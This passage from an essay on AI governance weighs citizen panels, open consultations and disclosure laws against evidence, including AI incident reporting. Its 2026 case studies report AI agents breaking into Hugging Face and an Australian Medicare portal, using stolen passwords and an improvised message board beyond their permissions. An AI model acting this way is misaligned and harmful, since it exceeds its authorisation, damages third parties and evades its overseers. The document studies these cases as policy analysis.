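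An AI company that runs a panel can decide what the panel may discuss. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, a summary of a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta set the agendas for their experiments in public input and did not have to follow the results. Chwalisz also criticised such projects for using narrow samples and filtering out people without knowledge of AI. This filtering makes a panel nearly useless for testing the technocratic objection, because it removes the people who supposedly cannot cope.

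A government panel would not necessarily be independent either. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that 100 randomly chosen Americans study AI for three months and then select sets of principles for AI models. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of these sets. The panel would have real influence and far more preparation than a weekend allows. But experts from government and industry would write its training materials, and a federal AI centre would play a central part in checking them. If those experts played down a danger, members might never learn enough to ask about it. Lafont's complaint that outsiders do not learn what a panel learns would also apply, unless the panel published its materials.

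None of Rose, DemNext or The Brussels Times describes a panel that received a frontier risk finding, such as a company's unredacted test results or an internal incident report. The success of panels on crime or democracy is encouraging, but it doesn't show how citizens would handle a report with many uncertain measurements and gaps in the evidence.

A simple experiment could help show how well lay people judge AI risk. Organisers could choose 300 people by lot and divide them at random into three groups. The first would study METR's published report on Anthropic with help from specialists who disagree about it, the second would read only newspaper coverage, and the third would read nothing. Everyone would then take a test on what METR had and had not found, and predict whether certain events would happen within a year, such as another evaluator finding a similar speedup. The test would measure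 understanding, and the predictions at least part of judgement. If the newspaper readers did worse than the people who had read nothing, technocrats would have evidence against publication that surveys of public ignorance cannot provide. Adding a group of specialists would show how much of the gap between them and lay people remains after lay people have had time to learn.

### Open consultations

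Governments more often invite comments from anyone. Aaronson and Moreno studied three such consultations on AI: an American one on powerful models that anyone can download, an Australian one on responsible AI in general, and a Colombian one on a national AI roadmap.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for | Five weeks in 2024 | Two months in 2023 | Nine days in 2024 |
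| Comments | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of published comments) | Academics (57.5%) |
| Preparation | Background notes and 52 sub-questions | Discussion paper, meetings and a virtual town hall | Draft plan, published two days earlier |
| Official response | A report that did not show what comments had changed | A report linking comments to planned actions | A final plan six days after comments closed |

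These responses cannot show what the public thinks or how well it judges AI risk, because the respondents chose to take part. In the American consultation, for example, anonymous contributors strongly favoured open-source AI, which suggests that the call reached people who already cared about that issue. A panel chosen by lot is much smaller than a national electorate, but its members do not take part merely because they hold strong views.

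The low numbers are also weak evidence that people cannot understand AI. Colombia's ministry did not attach its draft to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. Most people who answered the American consultation skipped most of its 52 questions, and some seemed confused by them. The questions were part of the problem, since even an enthusiast would struggle to answer them all in depth. Australia's materials were more helpful but still assumed that readers knew something about AI governance.

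Australia also tried harder to reach people. It held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and a series of smaller meetings. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that a scandal may have helped. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used an automated system to demand repayment of welfare benefits. People who had seen the scheme harm their neighbours had a reason to take an interest.

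Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response to comments. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which explained how comments had influenced its decision to set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards. Colombia's ministry said it had carefully analysed the comments and used them to improve the roadmap, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and pointed out no changes. Colombians could not tell whether officials had rejected their advice for good reasons or had never seriously considered it.

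A government could combine the two approaches. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare used public polling and deliberative research as well as an open call for evidence. An open call can bring in a nurse or software engineer who knows something officials would not have thought to ask about. A randomly chosen group can show what a wider range of people think once they have heard that evidence.

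## What happens after risk information is published

Governments' consultations on AI drew few comments, and a technical report on an AI model would probably find few readers too. Technocrats conclude that publishing it achieves little. But as with the railway accounts that Lippmann described, a few readers may be enough, because some of them can cost the company money or votes in a legislature. On this account, a finding takes effect in four steps:

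1. A company, an evaluator or a victim publishes it.
2. An intermediary works out what it means. A journalist might compare several companies' incident reports, for example.
3. Investors sell shares, customers leave, voters complain to legislators, or lawyers sue.
4. Managers decide that changing their conduct will cost less than enduring the pressure.

The second step needs few readers, but more than a handful helps. Suppose 20 outside specialists each have an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing the important passage in a report. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If only three of them are allowed to read the report, the chance is about 27 per cent. Specialists with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the real difference would be smaller. Noticing a problem achieves nothing unless somebody then puts pressure on the company.

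### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known test of publishing risk information is a US pollution register, the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress passed a law requiring American factories that handled large amounts of any of more than 300 chemicals to report how much of each they released into the air, water and land or sent elsewhere for disposal. The law did not require them to release less. The EPA published the first figures in June 1989, and between 1988 and 1995 reported releases fell by roughly 45 per cent.

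Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, estimated that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the first figures came out, after adjusting for market-wide movements. Journalists were also more likely to write about the heavier polluters. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

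Companies achieved some of the improvement by moving waste elsewhere. In *Toxics Release Information* (1998), Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova studied chemical companies over several years of publication. Those that lost more share value went on to release less waste on their own sites but shipped more elsewhere, and the total they generated hardly changed. An AI developer under similar pressure might hand its riskiest tests to a contractor that does not have to report incidents.

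Factories also estimated their own releases, so a new estimation method could lower the reported figures even if actual releases had not fallen. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that companies had claimed. They also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many kinds of measurement, about 30 per cent of figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. Reports on lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some companies misreported them.

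It is even harder to tell how much of the real fall was due to disclosure. Nobody had collected comparable figures before the register began, and other policies changed at about the same time. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA then asked companies to voluntarily cut 17 of the chemicals. Bui (2005) studied oil refineries and concluded that their toxic releases may have fallen partly as a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants.

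Drinking water offers a clearer comparison, because a US rule of the late 1990s required larger suppliers to mail an annual report on contaminants to every customer, while smaller ones could publicise theirs in other ways. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) estimates, from data on 517 suppliers in Massachusetts, that the mailing requirement cut violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Few households can choose another water supplier, so the pressure probably came from complaints or embarrassment rather than lost customers. Similar pressure could matter for AI dangers that nobody can avoid by choosing another product.

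### Why many disclosure laws fail

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such successes are rare. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure usually fails. Typically, a law requires a specialist to give facts to a lay person facing an unfamiliar decision, such as a borrower choosing a mortgage or a patient considering an operation. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts, the specialist has to present them clearly, and the lay person has to read, understand and use them. If each of the five steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Each new notice also competes with the others for attention.

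Evidence from online shopping supports them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. That is probably too few to give sellers a reason to improve their terms.

Most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples concern individual consumers. They are good evidence against a policy that relies on every parent to study a chatbot's safety report, but much weaker evidence against one that relies on insurers and reporters. The Toxics Release Inventory, for example, did not require people living near a factory to understand chemistry. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure appeals to lawmakers because it looks cheap and lets them appear to have dealt with a problem. This criticism does apply to AI, since a legislature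 could make AI companies publish reports instead of limiting what they may release.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure*, which compares disclosure policies that worked with others that did not. They describe a cycle in which people use new information to change their choices, and companies notice and respond. The information has to reach people in a form they can use when they are making a decision. Companies must also be able to see that it changed people's choices, and have a reason to respond. California's summary of AI incidents, for example, is anonymous, so an investor who read it would not know which company's shares to sell.

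The evidence for restaurant hygiene grades, a favourite example of successful disclosure, is weaker than it once seemed. Los Angeles began putting grades in restaurant windows in 1998, and an early study credited them with a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Admissions then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

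Some of the better evidence from AI comes from an outside audit of face-analysis software. *Whose Risks Count?* cites it as a case of companies narrowing accuracy gaps in their systems after an audit made those gaps public. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested software from the three companies that the first audit had named. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points in about a year. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The named companies might have improved anyway, but the comparison makes it likely that publicity helped.

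### What investors learn about AI incidents

Investors can respond to an AI incident only if they hear of it. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) took 307 incidents involving 21 US-listed companies from a public database and searched the companies' Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filings from the following 12 months.

| What the filings contained | Incidents |
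|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 |
| Only general warnings about a similar technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies disclosed only seven incidents, or 2.3 per cent, in any substantial way. Of the 278 general warnings, only 84 matched both the technology and the kind of harm. The disclosed incidents tended to have cost a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Two involved reported losses of about $304 million at Zillow, a property company, and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business.

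These findings don't show that the companies broke the law, which requires them to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors may also have known about the incidents from other sources. Every incident was already public, because the database relies on media reports, and the researchers did not search press releases or calls with investors. But they read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure that their keyword searches had missed.

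*Whose Risks Count?* reports a less gloomy figure because it measures whether companies disclosed the type of risk rather than the specific event. Half of the 1,901 incidents belonged to a type that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to things such as democracy or the supply of news. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, for instance, the company's filings already mentioned that type of risk. They did not mention the type of harm that occurred when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

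Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, propose that the SEC define which AI incidents companies must report promptly, as it did for cyberattacks in 2023. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, disclosed less than listed ones. Better disclosure rules would help investors price risks to a company, but would do less for people harmed in ways that cost the company nothing, since investors would have no financial reason to object.

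### The attack on Hugging Face

Two cases from 2026 show what companies and governments did before and after the public learned of a danger. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while looking for answers to a test of their hacking skills. Most of the dates given here come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

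| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report records no move to close the board |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents taking a hacking test | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store | They took it offline, told its maker about a flaw and restarted the hacking tests |
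| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge | Hugging Face later detected and stopped them |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face told the public about the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were involved | It told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

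Before the attack, the warnings had stayed inside OpenAI, the company with the most expertise and the most power to act. The managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Expertise was therefore not enough. Publishing the June alert might not have helped either, because outsiders could also have missed its importance.

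OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, before it announced its part in the attack, so public pressure cannot explain the decision. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July may have helped investigators connect the attack to OpenAI. But OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face passwords in the agents' files and would probably have contacted the company anyway.

Publicity may have had more influence on how much OpenAI explained. OpenAI (2026) called its first announcement preliminary, and a week later added that its models had also used exposed passwords for accounts on other services. On 26 August it published its technical report, and METR and Redwood released their redacted 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. This excluded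 the warnings in May and June, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

By September, members of Congress had questioned OpenAI and introduced a reporting bill. On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If so, the disclosure could not have started the inquiry, though it could have changed what the FTC looked into.

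### The Medicare portal

The second case included two weeks of restricted disclosure. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the controls on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

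OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of its agents' past behaviour, but told nobody in the Australian government until 10 September. It then emailed an inbox for public tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff found the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, informed the country's digital intelligence agency and took the site offline that evening.

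This part of the case supports the technocratic objection. Officials removed the immediate danger nine days before the public heard about it, and an earlier announcement might have sent attackers to a website that was still vulnerable. But the private channel worked badly in other ways. The news did not reach the prime minister's office or the government's own specialists at Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September. An adviser to the responsible minister had suggested briefing the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised", so the prospect of public questions was an explicit reason for telling the experts.

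Officials also worried that OpenAI would go public first. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to promise to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay.

He also announced a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the responsible minister asked for the site's data to be moved to a safer platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the end of the month, the government had ordered departments to check the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Some of this might have happened without publicity. Officials had begun on 16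 September to discuss how to retire the site, and Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI regulation earlier in the year.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had waited to understand the facts, but had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. A system of restricted disclosure would depend heavily on this kind of self-reporting.

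On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, AI companies would have to report such behaviour immediately. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. Albanese went further and said that national standards due by the end of the year would require it. The government did not release the review's findings, so Australians could read the recommendations but not the evidence for them. The emails and texts became public on 23 November, after a senator asked for them.

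### Looking for the predicted harms

Technocrats predict that publication will cause panic, help attackers or produce bad laws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that news of the Medicare breach dominated Australian headlines and fuelled worries about AI, but does not describe a panic. It also cites a poll in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The pollsters asked in August, before the Medicare news, so the results do not reflect its effect on public opinion. Ministers said from the start that the access was unacceptable but its impact "relatively minor", which may have helped to keep the reaction in proportion.

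Misuse is harder to rule out. OpenAI's technical report describes how its agents combined stolen passwords with software flaws, in enough detail to interest a skilled attacker. OpenAI had reported the flaws in the software store to the store's maker and helped check the repairs. Neither the report nor the press coverage identifies anyone who copied the methods, but a successful attacker would have little reason to disclose the attack.

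It is too early to judge the laws. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Australia plans a new regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". The government will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. A badly drafted offence could discourage companies from searching their own records, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare incident. The government seems aware of this danger. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report promptly are likely to receive some protection from penalties.

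Medicine provides clearer evidence of harm, though technocrats mention this kind of harm less often. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for individual heart surgeons. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, which harmed those patients' health. The states had adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but doctors knew things about their patients that the adjustment missed.

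AI companies could improve their published figures by looking for fewer problems. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in their records. One searches 90 per cent of its records and reports 90 incidents, while the other searches 10 per cent and reports 10. A newspaper that ranked them by reported incidents would rank the less careful company as safer. Regulators could make this less likely by requiring each company to publish what share of its records it searched, and by having outsiders check a random sample of the rest.
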